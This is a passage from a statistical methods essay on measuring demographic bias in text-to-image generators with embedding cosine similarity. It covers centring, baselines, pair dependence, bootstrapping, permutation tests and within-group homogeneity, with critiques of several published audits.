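(The figure of 0.82 involves a correction. Marwood and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.97 between these pictures and their category's centroid, which would imply about 0.94 for two single pictures. But their table also compares each collection with the others in both directions, and the two directions should imply the same cross-group similarity. They do for all the other collections, to within 0.005. For this one they agree only if the 0.97 is really about 0.91.)

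Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem when comparing many prompts in *MineTheGap*, which searches automatically for prompts that produce biased pictures. The method compares the pictures with varied descriptions of what the prompt could mean. They divide each prompt's score by its average picture-to-text similarity because they consider absolute values meaningful only between closely related things. Even after this adjustment, the correlation between their ranking of occupations and real employment statistics depended on the encoder. It was 0.72 with CLIP, but 0.63 with SigLIP and 0.62 with SigLIP 2, two later encoders also trained on captions.

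File handling may also affect the score. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) tests whether a simple classifier can tell from an embedding how a picture was processed, including six JPEG compression settings and four resizing methods. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) follows up with the same kinds of processing and camera properties. If an embedding carries such traces, two sets of files can differ for reasons unrelated to the people in them. Ghosh and Caliskan's bands are therefore specific to their resizing method as well as their encoder. The risk of such differences is greatest when an auditor compares generators that deliver different kinds of file.

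### Subtracting the common part

An obvious response is to subtract the mean vector of a reference collection and rescale, which is called centring.

Suppose the common part contributes 0.60 to every cosine, including a picture's cosine with itself, which is 1. Only 0.40 is then left for whatever distinguishes one picture from another. A raw score *s* becomes

$$\frac{s-0.60}{1-0.60}$$

so 0.80 becomes 0.50 and 0.70 becomes 0.25. The first pair looked slightly more alike than the second, and now it looks twice as alike. Neither description is wrong, but "twice as alike" depends entirely on what the auditor subtracted.

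Ghosh and Caliskan's scores show how much this choice matters. The table treats the two averages for COCO photographs as if either could be the common part of their scores, which is only an illustration:

| Compared with "person" | Raw score | Common part of 0.47 | Common part of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Man" | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| "Woman" | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| "Person of nonbinary gender" | 0.41 | −0.11 | 0.16 |

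The choice of baseline determines whether the pictures for "person of nonbinary gender" are less or more like the "person" pictures than random photographs are. The gap between "man" and "woman" grows from 0.05 to 0.09 or 0.07, depending on the baseline, but it is no more reliable, because the formula magnifies random variation by the same factor.

The formula assumes that every picture contains the same amount of the common part. Conformity is a measure of how far that is false. Take a neutral picture and two others, A and B, with these invented values:

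| | Neutral | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product with the reference mean | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Raw cosine with the neutral picture | 1 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Cosine after centring | 1 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

The squared length of the reference mean is again 0.60. A has the higher raw score, but it is also the more ordinary picture, so it scores high against everything. After full centring, B is closer. Centring can therefore change the order of two groups as well as the gap between them, and an auditor who centres should report both the raw and centred scores.

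The choice of reference collection can distort the scores even more. If an auditor has equal numbers of "man" and "woman" pictures and subtracts the mean of exactly those pictures, the centred "man" mean vector is half the difference between the two group means, and the centred "woman" mean vector is its negative. The cosine between them is −1, however alike the men and women looked. Any neutral mean vector's similarity to one must then be the negative of its similarity to the other. A large outside collection avoids this, but if it consists of everyday photographs, the centred scores will still reflect everything that portraits have in common.

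An average of zero also doesn't show that centring has worked. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) explains that the average cosine between random items is zero whenever the data have a mean of zero, whatever shape they form. The embeddings can still sit in a few tight clusters. Yu and colleagues argue that CLIP's embeddings form many clusters, one for each broad kind of subject, and that a model with a single centre therefore treats rare but valid subjects as abnormal. An audit of who counts as normal could then mistake a group for an outlier only because it seldom appears in the reference photographs.

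Centring may also remove useful information. Parupudi tested a stronger version on 19 text encoders, removing the ten directions in which the embeddings varied most. For the nine encoders with a few dominant directions, the rank correlation between cosine similarity and the reference labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417. For the ten encoders whose embeddings were already well spread, the correlation fell by 0.014 because the removed directions carried real information. These results are for text, but they are a good reason to test centring on images with known similarities before relying on it.

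### Could the score be arbitrary?

The problems so far concern the level of a cosine. A deeper problem is that a cosine can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale, as Steck and colleagues showed for recommendation models. In these models, the dot product of a user vector and a product vector predicts how much the user will like the product.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user is (3, 1) and two products are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predicted scores are 4 and 2, and the cosine between the products is 0. Now double the first number of each product and halve the first number of the user:

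- The user becomes (1.5, 1), and the products become (2, 1) and (2, −1).
- The predictions are still 4 and 2.
- The cosine between the products is now 3/5, or 0.6.

The predictions give no reason to prefer one version over the other. Steck and colleagues show that training fixes the scaling if it penalises large numbers in the user and product vectors separately, but not if it penalises them in the combined predictions. They also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 products from five clusters, so that they knew which products belonged together. Three ways of scaling the same trained model gave very different similarities between products.

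Their proofs cover only linear models. They expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, because different layers can have different penalties, but they don't demonstrate this. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the result but disputes how widely it applies. CLIP scales its embeddings to length 1 before calculating its training loss, so stretching a dimension would normally change the cosines that training adjusts. Scaling them only after training doesn't help, because the stretching has already changed their directions.

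Bouhsine's proof omits the case where some dimensions stretch while others shrink and every embedding still has length 1. This would require the embeddings to be arranged in a very particular way, which is unlikely for thousands of varied pictures. The objection to Steck and colleagues therefore seems right for CLIP. Their warning still applies to encoders trained without cosines, such as many image classifiers.

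CLIP's training compares pictures only with captions. Suppose two pictures each have a cosine of 0.8 with the caption "a cat". In two dimensions, with the caption at (1, 0), each picture could be at (0.8, 0.6) or (0.8, −0.6). The cosine between the pictures is 1 if they are at the same point and 0.28 if they are at different points, and their cosines with this one caption don't determine which. Some researchers concluded that CLIP's picture-to-picture similarities are partly accidental.

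Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, point out that there are many captions. A second caption at (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.96 with the first position and 0 with the second, so the two captions together fix where each picture is. In 512 dimensions, 512 captions are enough if none is a combination of the others. The similarities between pictures and captions then determine the similarities between pictures, though small errors in the caption scores could still become larger errors between pictures if the captions all point in similar directions.

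The experimental evidence is more contested. *Cross the Gap* (2025) converts one picture into a text-like form before comparing it with others. This improves searches for similar pictures when the encoder was trained only with captions. It does not improve them with SLIP, which was also trained to match two altered copies of the same picture. *Cross the Gap* takes this as evidence that training with captions alone leaves the distances between pictures poorly calibrated.

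Another explanation, from Herzog and Wang, is that the conversion reduces a picture to roughly one word, which is enough to score well on these tests. They compared encoders on an easy set of cat and dog photographs. When the search started from words, CLIP scored 99.3 out of 100. When it started from a picture, CLIP scored 87.1, but DINOv2 and DINOv3, which were trained without captions, scored only 81.8 and 84.3. So caption training can't be what makes searching from a picture harder. Given a photograph of a cat on a sofa, the encoder can't determine whether the cat or the sofa matters.

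This reading seems better, and it is also more useful for an audit. A CLIP score between two portraits isn't arbitrary, but it measures a vague overall similarity that mixes together everything in the pictures. Training on cosines also doesn't guarantee that embeddings will be well spread across the space. Among Parupudi's text encoders, E5-Mistral was trained with a cosine objective, yet much of the variation in its embeddings is still concentrated in a few directions.

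### A floor, a ceiling and a ranking

An auditor can interpret a score by comparing it with two others, measured with the same encoder and the same image preparation. One is the floor, the average similarity of unrelated pictures. These pictures should be of the same general type as those in the audit, so the best floor for portraits comes from a varied collection of other portraits. Wolfe and Caliskan's averages for real faces show why. A score of 0.59 may suggest resemblance if the floor comes from random photographs of any subject, but it could be what any two faces get.

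To find the ceiling, the auditor runs the neutral prompt again with new random noise and calculates the cross-group similarity between the two sets of "person" pictures. Both sets come from the same prompt, so this is the score to expect when changing the wording has no effect. It will be below 1 because the generator draws a different person each time.

The meaning of the published scores, 0.64 for "man" and 0.59 for "woman", depends heavily on the floor and ceiling. If the floor were 0.45 and the ceiling 0.80, "man" would be 54% of the way up and "woman" 40%, which would suggest that replacing "person" with either word changes the pictures a good deal. If the floor were 0.55 and the ceiling 0.66, "man" would be at 82% and "woman" at 36%, which would suggest that "man" changes the pictures much less than "woman" does.

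One ceiling isn't quite enough, because a very uniform group of images can reach it without matching the group it is compared with. In Marwood and colleagues' data, the average similarity is about 0.70 both among photographs of the same category and between those photographs and Stable Diffusion's pictures at the default setting, so the photographs' ceiling alone would suggest that the two groups match. But the generated pictures have an average similarity of about 0.82 with one another, and a classifier trained only on them recognised 26.3% of real photographs, compared with 80.8% for one trained on photographs. The auditor should therefore rerun the named prompts as well as the neutral one.

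Without these anchors, a reader can safely use only the order of the scores in a published table. Stretching or shifting the whole scale doesn't change the order, so it doesn't matter whether an encoder's usual range is 0.3 to 0.8 or 0.7 to 0.9. But the order can still reflect how uniform or ordinary a group's pictures are, and it holds only within one encoder. To combine encoders, an auditor should rank the groups with each one and compare the rankings, since averaging CLIP and DINO scores would mix two different scales.

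## How large must a similarity gap be before it can be trusted?

Running the same prompts again with new random noise would give slightly different scores, so even which of two groups scores higher can be due to chance. In the caste study, Ghosh argues that the gaps are significant, especially because each score averages 10,000 comparisons, but gives no confidence interval or significance test for them.

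But the comparisons reuse the same 200 pictures. If one picture of a "person from India" is an unusually tight headshot, it shifts 100 cosines. Statisticians call averages of this kind U-statistics, and *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers* (Laforgue, Staerman and Clémençon, 2020) describes the dependence between the comparisons as an extra difficulty.

### From pairs back to pictures

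The variance of such an average has three parts, as *Enhanced Lepage-type test statistics for location-scale shifts with right-skewed data* (2025) shows for a related statistic. One comes from comparisons that share a picture from one set, one from comparisons that share a picture from the other set, and one from single comparisons. For the cross-group similarity *S* of *n* neutral pictures and *k* pictures from a named group, this gives

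$$\mathrm{Var}(S)=\frac{(k-1)\,\sigma_p^2+(n-1)\,\sigma_g^2+\sigma^2}{nk}$$

- $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the cosine between one random neutral picture and one random picture from the named group.
- $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance among neutral pictures in their average similarity to everything the named prompt could produce.
- $\sigma_g^2$ is the same for the named group's pictures and their average similarity to neutral ones.

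Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 50 pictures on each side, the pair-level standard deviation σ is 0.10, and the two picture-level standard deviations are 0.06. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(S)=\frac{49\times0.0036+49\times0.0036+0.01}{2500}\approx0.000145$$

and the standard error, its square root, is about 0.012. Treating the 2,500 pairs as independent keeps only the 0.01 in the numerator and gives a standard error of 0.002, which is six times too small. The 2,500 comparisons carry about as much information as 69 independent ones would.

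With 100 pictures on each side, the shortcut gives 0.001 and the formula gives 0.0085, so the shortcut gets worse as the study grows. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (Huang, 2026) found the same problem for pairs within a single set, using a simple model where the true answer is known. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 30.7% of the time with 40 items (780 pairs) and 15.7% with 160 items (12,720 pairs). Methods that accounted for pairs sharing items reached 92.8% to 94.0%.

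An auditor who knows only the pair-level standard deviation, σ, can still bound the standard error, which can't exceed σ/√*n* with *n* pictures on each side. For the caste study, even a generous σ of 0.20 would give a standard error of at most 0.02 per score. The gap of 0.40 between the high-caste and Dalit scores is therefore too large to be explained by sampling error, but the Shudra and Adivasi scores, which differ by 0.01, could easily switch order in a new sample. Ghosh's main finding holds because the gap is large, and the 10,000 comparisons add little support.

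All of this assumes that the claim is about the generator. Huang points out that an average over all pairs in a fixed set is exact for that set. Someone who only wanted to describe Ghosh's 200 pictures would therefore need no interval.

### An interval for the gap

The easiest way to get an interval for the similarity gap is to resample the pictures, which statisticians call bootstrapping:

1. Draw 50 pictures at random from the 50 neutral ones, putting each back after drawing it. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
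2. Do the same for the "man" pictures and for the "woman" pictures.
3. Calculate both scores with the same redrawn neutral pictures, and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting gaps is an approximate 95% interval.

This is quick because each score is the dot product of two mean vectors. Resampling the 2,500 cosines instead would repeat the mistake of treating them as independent.

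The neutral pictures have to stay together in step 3 because an ordinary-looking portrait raises both scores, and the subtraction removes most of that. Suppose that a neutral picture's average similarity to the men and its average similarity to the women have a correlation of 0.8, with the other numbers as before. A gap of 0.05 then gets these intervals:

| Method | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
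| Same neutral pictures for both scores | 0.024 to 0.076 |
| Neutral pictures redrawn separately for each score | 0.017 to 0.083 |
| All pairs treated as independent | 0.044 to 0.056 |

If these invented values are roughly right, Ghosh and Caliskan's gap of 0.05 between "man" and "woman" is probably not due to random noise. Anyone with their pictures could calculate the real interval. Even an interval entirely above zero wouldn't show that most of the neutral pictures are of men, because a balanced set can also have a gap that is reliably above zero.

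The corrected gap includes the similarity within each named group. Bootstrapping can inflate that similarity because a redrawn set contains duplicate images, and each has a cosine of 1 with its copy. Huang's version of the bootstrap leaves out comparisons between copies.

### What shuffling the labels tests

Many studies use a permutation test instead. The auditor pools the "man" and "woman" pictures, splits them at random into two sets of 50, and recalculates the gap. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of random splits that produced a gap at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

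The shuffle assumes that the labels make no difference, so either prompt was equally likely to produce any of the pictures. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, explain that the test is exact under this assumption, even in small samples. But nobody thinks that a generator draws the same pictures for "man" and "woman", and rejecting that assumption doesn't show which set the neutral pictures are closer to. The two sets can differ in clothes, poses or variety and still be equally close to the neutral pictures. Ritzwoller and colleagues quote John Tukey, who thought it foolish to ask whether two effects differ, because they always do "in some decimal place". He thought statisticians should first ask whether they can tell the direction of the difference.

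With equal numbers of pictures, shuffling is usually a decent approximation for comparing averages too. With unequal numbers, it can be badly wrong. Suppose there are 80 "man" pictures whose similarities to the neutral set have a standard deviation of 0.02, and 20 "woman" pictures with a standard deviation of 0.08. The true standard error of the gap, for a given neutral set, is 0.018. Shuffling mixes the more variable similarities into the larger set, which lowers the estimated standard error to 0.010. If the two sets were equally close to the neutral set on average, a test at the 5% level would still find a difference about 28% of the time. Dividing the gap by its estimated standard error, recalculated in every shuffle, fixes this in large samples.

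Shuffling also keeps the neutral pictures fixed, so it doesn't account for chance variation in which neutral pictures the generator made. The bootstrap includes that variation, and it gives a range of plausible gaps rather than a yes or no. For an auditor who wants to know whether two sets differ at all, the gap is a poor statistic to shuffle. Maximum mean discrepancy is better, and *Minimax optimality of permutation tests* (2020) covers it as a standard case.

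*T2IAT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a sensible shuffling test. It used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate images from prompts about science and the arts that didn't specify gender. For each subject, it calculated a similarity gap between male and female versions, then tested whether the two gaps differed. With 1,000 shuffles, the p-value was 0.200 for science against arts and below 0.001 for careers against family. The paper's formula shuffles prompts, but its results describe shuffling images. The difference matters because each prompt produced ten images that probably resemble one another, and shuffling whole prompts keeps them together.

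*VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (Sun, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar test to sets of 30 videos. The researchers averaged the CLIP embeddings of 20 frames into one vector per video and shuffled whole videos, so the frames didn't count as separate evidence. Women were more associated with pleasantness than men (p < 0.001), but European American and African American women didn't differ significantly (p = 0.351).

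Their test for a single set is less clear. It measures, for example, whether videos of software engineers are closer to videos of men or of women, much as an audit of defaults does. They suggest permuting the elements of the single set. But reordering the engineer videos doesn't change their total, so the shuffle would have to involve something else, such as the labels on the videos of men and women.

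### When pairs become the sample

*Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, the 2026 study of attractiveness, treats pairs as independent. The researchers generated 13,200 faces with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and another 13,200 with version 3.5 Medium, using prompts such as "Front photo of a trustworthy Black woman". Each combination of attribute, race and gender has 200 faces, cropped to remove clothes and backgrounds. For each set, they calculated the distance from every face to every "attractive" face of the same race and gender, and to every "unattractive" one, producing two lists of 40,000 distances.

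They then compared the two lists with a t-test or a Mann-Whitney test, depending on the shape of the data. A Mann-Whitney test ranks all the values together and checks whether one list tends to rank higher. Both tests assume independent values, but each neutral face, for example, appears in 200 values on each list, and they describe no adjustment for this. Every result but one was significant, which is not surprising with 80,000 values per test.

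A second analysis used correlations between embeddings instead of distances, with Mann-Whitney tests throughout. In version 3.5, the neutral faces of Asian women were closer to "attractive" than to "unattractive" faces by 0.003, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. If the pair-level standard deviation is 0.05, the picture-level standard deviations are 0.03, and the correlation between a neutral face's two averages is again 0.8, the standard error of this shift is about 0.0033, which is larger than the shift itself. Treating the pairs as independent reduces the standard error to 0.00035, so the same shift appears to be more than eight standard errors. The real values may differ, but the published p-value can't rule out chance. Under the same assumptions, the shift of 0.073 for White women, measured with the face-recognition encoder ArcFace, would be far larger than its standard error.

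The second analysis also tested in only one direction, towards "attractive". In version 2.1, neutral faces in some groups were closer to "unattractive" faces, by up to 0.068 with CLIP and 0.088 with ArcFace. The study calls these shifts non-significant, though they are more than 20 times as large as the 0.003. It concludes that version 2.1 has only weak neutral defaults. A better reading is that the test couldn't detect a default towards "unattractive", since the distance analysis found that neutral faces in version 2.1 did lean that way.

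*When Algorithms Play Favorites* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, supports this reading. They compared the mean vectors of the version 2.1 sets and found neutral faces generally closer to unattractive ones in every group. They also report t-tests, but two mean vectors give only one distance, and they don't explain which values went into the tests.

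Accounting for the dependence between pairs that share an item can weaken or change a conclusion. Huang cites a comparison over all pairs in another benchmark whose p-value rose from below 0.001 to 0.04 after this correction. Resampling the 200 faces in each set could correct the lookism study's analysis and would require no new images.

### Seeds, wordings and versions

A gap can depend on the prompt's wording and the generator's version, as well as on the random seeds discussed so far. Ghosh and Caliskan used one wording for "person", and Ghosh used one for each caste label. Thousands more images from "a front-facing photo of a person" would give a very precise estimate of the gap for that phrase, but no information about the gap for "a portrait of a person" or "someone smiling at the camera".

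Suppose that the true gap varies between reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the luck of the seeds is as in the earlier example. The standard error for the average gap over all such wordings is then:

| Wordings | Pictures per group for each wording | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.019 |

Generating a hundred times as many pictures without adding wordings barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 50 over ten wordings cuts it by more than half. Five pictures are too few to judge any one wording reliably, but the average over all ten is much more informative. To get a confidence interval, the auditor would resample whole wordings, keeping each one's pictures together.

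Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) illustrate how much the choice of unit matters in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*. They generated 100 images for each of 150 prompts, which named an occupation, a place or a surname. They measured how far the racial mix for each prompt was from US census data, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The generator Flux Schnell had an average distance of 0.310, with a 95% interval of 0.309 to 0.320.

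But the distances have a standard deviation of 0.174. If the 150 prompts are treated as the sample, the interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.34, five times as wide as the narrow one. The narrow interval is suitable for a claim about only these prompts, while a claim about occupations, places and surnames in general needs the wide one. Neither interval accounts for changes in wording, because every surname prompt, for instance, uses the same sentence. Mucher and colleagues also compare groups by cosine similarity but report no intervals for the differences.

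Wu and colleagues' matched triplets avoid the problem of shared pictures because no picture belongs to two triplets. Each triplet yields one difference, the neutral picture's similarity to its masculine partner minus its similarity to its feminine one. The standard error is then the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of their number. Because they used five seeds for each GCC caption, it is safer to average the five differences for each caption first and count 418 units rather than 2,090.

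Wu and colleagues published their similarities without confidence intervals. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error for GCC is about 0.005, and the masculine lean of 0.015 is about three times that. For COCO, with 51,219 triplets, the standard error is about 0.0004, or 0.001 if every five captions describe the same photograph and are counted as one unit. The feminine lean of 0.005 that CLIP gives for COCO is therefore hard to attribute to chance. The two caption sets probably do lean in opposite directions with CLIP, which is good evidence that a result from one kind of prompt may not hold for another. The 1,000 seeds that Wu and colleagues ran for the caption about falling balloons can't show whether the caption sets differ, because they all use one caption.

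It makes more sense to report each version of a generator separately than to average across versions, since two or three releases aren't a random sample. In the lookism study, ArcFace embeddings of neutral faces were closer to "unattractive" for every group in version 2.1, but closer to "attractive" for every group except Asian men in version 3.5. An average of the two would not describe either version.

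### Ranking 27 countries at once

An audit that compares many groups will find some differences by chance. Ghosh and Caliskan's 27 countries form 351 pairs. Even if all 27 were equally similar to "person", testing every pair at the 5% level would find about 18 differences on average. The ranking would also look convincing, because independent errors of 0.01 in each score would typically spread the countries over about 0.04 from top to bottom.

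Holm's correction is a common way to limit false positives when running several tests. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is too large. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) applies it to six tests, one for each racial or ethnic category, that compare people's attractiveness ratings of generated faces with ratings of photographs. The generated faces got higher ratings in all six, with every corrected p-value below 0.001. Before testing, the study averaged the ratings for each picture so that several ratings of one face didn't count as several faces.

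For 351 comparisons, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.00014. With the standard error of 0.013 from the earlier example, two countries would need to differ by about 0.05, compared with 0.026 for a single comparison planned in advance. The gap of 0.14 between Ghosh and Caliskan's two clusters of countries is well above 0.05. Many of the differences within each cluster are smaller than that, so the order of closely ranked countries, such as third and fourth, may not be reliable.

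Comparing many countries can also strengthen a result. "Man" scored higher than "woman" in 23 countries and lower in three, with one tie. Each country has its own "person", "man" and "woman" pictures, so no picture counts towards two countries. If "man" and "woman" were equally likely to score higher in each country, a split at least this lopsided would happen about once in 11,000 audits. This calculation doesn't require estimating how much the cosines vary, but it can't rule out a shared fault such as the black squares.

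## What does similarity within one group's pictures show?

An image generator could draw plenty of Middle Eastern people and still give them all much the same face. Comparing pictures of "a person" with pictures of each group wouldn't reveal this, so auditors also compare a group's pictures with one another. They take high similarity within a group as a sign that the generator has one look for that group. This similarity can also raise the group's score when its pictures are compared with those of "a person".

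In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) tested whether Stable Diffusion XL makes people of the same racial group look alike. They had in mind Edward Said's critique of Orientalism, the Western habit of depicting Eastern peoples as simple and all alike. In a small sample of the generator's pictures, the Middle Eastern men all had beards and brown skin, and the women all seemed to wear traditional clothes. The researchers then made 1,000 pictures for each of six racial groups and compared the faces within each group, using embeddings from an encoder trained to recognise individual people. These embeddings describe only the face. Middle Eastern faces were the most alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61, and White faces were the least alike.

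After they trained the generator further on real portraits from Flickr, the average fell from 0.61 to 0.41 for Middle Eastern faces and from 0.54 to 0.39 for Latinx faces. The encoder was the same both times, so it can't be the whole reason for the original 0.61.

But the researchers used an automatic classifier to label the Flickr portraits by race, and it had the most trouble identifying Latinx and Middle Eastern faces. Those are also the two groups whose average similarity fell the most. If some portraits with those labels showed people from other groups, the retrained generator may have gained variety partly by drawing people who look less Middle Eastern or Latinx.

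How often a group appears is a separate matter from how varied it looks. In 10,000 pictures of "a photo of a person", the classifier labelled 47% of the people White, 33% Black, 5% Indian and 3% Asian. Black people were common in these pictures, yet Black faces were more alike than White ones. The classifier also labelled 65% of the people male. (The paper later says that the "vast majority" of the faces are White men, which can't be right if only 47% are White.)

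### Whole pictures and faces

In their audit against census data, Mucher and colleagues also compared faces and whole pictures. They had about 15,000 pictures from each of three generators: Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell. Every prompt asked for an ID-style portrait with a neutral expression and a clean background. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort the pictures by the person's apparent race.

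They used a version of CLIP (ViT-H-14) for the whole picture and an encoder from the InsightFace project for the face. For each group they calculated a *homogeneity gap*:

$$\text{homogeneity gap}=\text{similarity within the group}-\text{similarity to pictures outside it}$$

The subtraction removes whatever all the portraits share, such as the ID-photo framing. It also makes the gap depend on how distinctive a group is, not only how uniform. Suppose one group's pictures have an average cosine of 0.50 with each other and 0.40 with other groups' pictures, while a second group's averages are 0.70 and 0.65. The second group is much more uniform, but its gap is half as large (0.05 against 0.10).

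Mucher and colleagues found that Black-classified pictures were more alike than those of other groups in all three generators, so that result doesn't depend on the subtraction. The effect was clearest in Flux Schnell, where Black-classified faces had a homogeneity gap of 0.110 even though the generator's faces were otherwise the most varied of the three.

For Asian-classified pictures, the gap was larger with CLIP than with the face encoder, at 0.088 against 0.065 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 0.106 against 0.083 in Imagen. Mucher and colleagues take this to mean that the pictures share a style more than a face. That may be true, but a difference of 0.02 is hard to interpret because the two encoders use different scales. *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (2026) reports an average face similarity of 0.04 between real photographs of different people, whereas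 CLIP gives photographs of different people's faces around 0.6.

Ranking the groups separately with each encoder is safer. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, White-classified faces had a larger gap (0.107) than Asian-classified faces (0.065), so Asian faces weren't unusually uniform by this measure. If Asian pictures ranked higher with CLIP than with the face encoder, that would be better evidence of a shared style.

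The generators also rank differently depending on what is measured:

| Generator | Distance from census | Average CLIP similarity | Skin lightness in Black-classified pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | 0.310 | 0.500 | 48.0 |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 0.312 | 0.592 | 50.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.452 | 0.614 | 31.5 |

A census distance of 0.310 means that, for the average prompt, 31% of the pictures would have to show someone of a different race to match US census data. Lightness runs from 0 (black) to 100 (white). Stable Diffusion 3.5 was furthest from the census. It had the widest range of skin tones, but its pictures and faces were the most alike, so it would rank as the most diverse of the three by skin tone and the least diverse by embeddings.

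All three generators drew too few Black people relative to the census. Imagen produced only 172 pictures in total of people classified as Black, and it fell short of the census share for every prompt where that share was above 5%. Imagen and Flux Schnell drew too many White people, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew too few. Stable Diffusion 3.5 also drew more Asian CEOs and actors than expected from the census, but fewer Asian nail technicians.

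These counts are least reliable for Hispanic people. Two of the researchers labelled 300 of the pictures themselves. Overall, they agreed well with each other (kappa 0.786) and fairly well with Gemini (0.715 on average), but agreement on the Hispanic category was only 0.463. When the labels differed, the alternative was White in 59% of cases, and Gemini tended to choose Hispanic where the researchers chose White.

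Uncertain labels affect the homogeneity gap as well as the counts. If some of the pictures labelled Hispanic look just like those labelled White, the Hispanic group becomes more varied and more similar to the White group. Both changes shrink its gap. A small gap for Hispanic people could therefore reflect uncertain labels rather than a generator that produces varied pictures of them.

### Narrow prompts and small groups

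Some prompts should produce similar pictures. In Imagen, the surnames Nguyen, Kim and Tran had some of the largest homogeneity gaps, at 0.239, 0.237 and 0.219. But Kim was also one of the surnames whose racial mix was closest to the census, with a distance below 0.1 in all three generators. Most people named Kim in the United States are Asian, so an accurate set of pictures would mostly show Asian people, while the pictures outside the set show people of various races.

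A set's racial makeup can create a gap by itself. Suppose that two faces of the same race have an average similarity of 0.30 and two faces of different races 0.15. The "Kim" set contains only Asian faces, which are no more alike than any other Asian faces, so the average similarity within the set is 0.30. A fifth of the pictures outside the set also show Asian people, so the average similarity to the outside pictures is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.18. The gap is 0.12, even though the generator hasn't given people called Kim a special look beyond making them all Asian.

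A fairer test would compare Kim with Schmidt, another surname for which every generator produced a racial mix close to the census. If "Kim" faces were still much more alike than "Schmidt" faces, the narrowness of the prompt would be a much weaker explanation. Narrowness could also explain similarity within a country's pictures, since "a person from Papua New Guinea" is a narrower request than "a person".

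Mucher and colleagues found that Imagen's faces with a skin lightness below 40 had an average similarity of 0.405, compared with 0.183 for faces between 40 and 55. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) used 0.356 as the score at which the face-recognition encoder ArcFace wrongly matches one in 10,000 pairs of different people. If the scales are comparable, ArcFace would match a typical pair of these dark-skinned faces as the same person.

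However, only 40 of Imagen's pictures had skin that dark. If they came from a few prompts, the score could reflect those prompts instead of the skin tone. For instance, 20 pictures from each of two prompts would average 0.405 if the similarity were 0.62 within a prompt and 0.20 between prompts. An auditor could check this by averaging only pairs from different prompts. The general pattern is more convincing than the size of Imagen's difference, because darker faces were more alike in all three generators. In Flux Schnell, the average was 0.342 for the darkest faces and 0.251 for the lightest.

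Even 0.183 is well above the 0.04 for two real people, so these generators may be repeating faces in general. Mucher and colleagues show two Stable Diffusion portraits, one of "a person from Oakland" and one of "a person from Queens", with a face similarity of 0.838. In the mask-removal study, two photographs of the same real person had an average similarity of 0.71.

But how the pictures were prepared may account for part of the difference. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) shows that face encoders give pictures of different people higher similarity scores when they receive whole images instead of aligned face crops, because the images share backgrounds and framing. For one encoder, this raised the threshold for declaring a match from 0.288 to 0.402.

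### Which variance did the 2023 audit report?

Ghosh and Caliskan also compared pictures of people from the same country with one another. They report variances of 0.10 to 0.12 for people from the USA, the UK, Australia, Germany, New Zealand and Canada, but below 0.01 for people from Papua New Guinea, Egypt, Bangladesh and Ethiopia. They conclude that the generator's pictures vary more for groups with more privilege.

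A tenfold difference would be strong evidence of homogenization, but they give no formula for the variance. Here are three things it could be, assuming that each embedding has length 1:

| The variance describes | 0.10 to 0.12 would mean | Below 0.01 would mean |
|---|---|---|
| How far the embeddings spread around their mean vector | An average cosine of 0.88 to 0.90 | An average cosine of about 0.99 or more |
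| How much the cosines differ from pair to pair | A standard deviation of 0.32 to 0.35 | A standard deviation below 0.10 |
| How much each number in the embedding varies, on average | Impossible with 512 numbers | True of any set of pictures |

The first reading fits their argument best, but it requires the 50 pictures of "a person from Papua New Guinea" to be almost identical, even though each started from different random noise. It would also make the American pictures surprisingly uniform. The real photographs of White people that Wolfe and Caliskan studied have a variance of about 0.43 on this scale.

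On the second reading, the similarity scores for pairs of American pictures would have to vary widely. Half of the pairs might score about 0.30 and the other half about 0.95, for example, which is hard to imagine for front-facing portraits from a single prompt. A low variance also wouldn't mean that the pictures were alike. If every pair scored exactly 0.40, the variance would be zero, even though no two pictures were very similar.

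The third reading can't be right if the embeddings were scaled to length 1, because the squares of the numbers in each embedding then add up to 1. With 512 numbers, the average variance can't exceed 1/512, or about 0.002. If Ghosh and Caliskan didn't scale the embeddings, 0.10 would be possible, but the figures would also depend on the embeddings' lengths.

None of these readings is fully satisfactory, so it isn't safe to convert the figures into within-group similarities or to say that the American pictures were ten times as varied. The countries might still be in the right order, unless the second reading is correct. The pictures are public, so anyone can settle this by calculating the average cosine similarity for each country.

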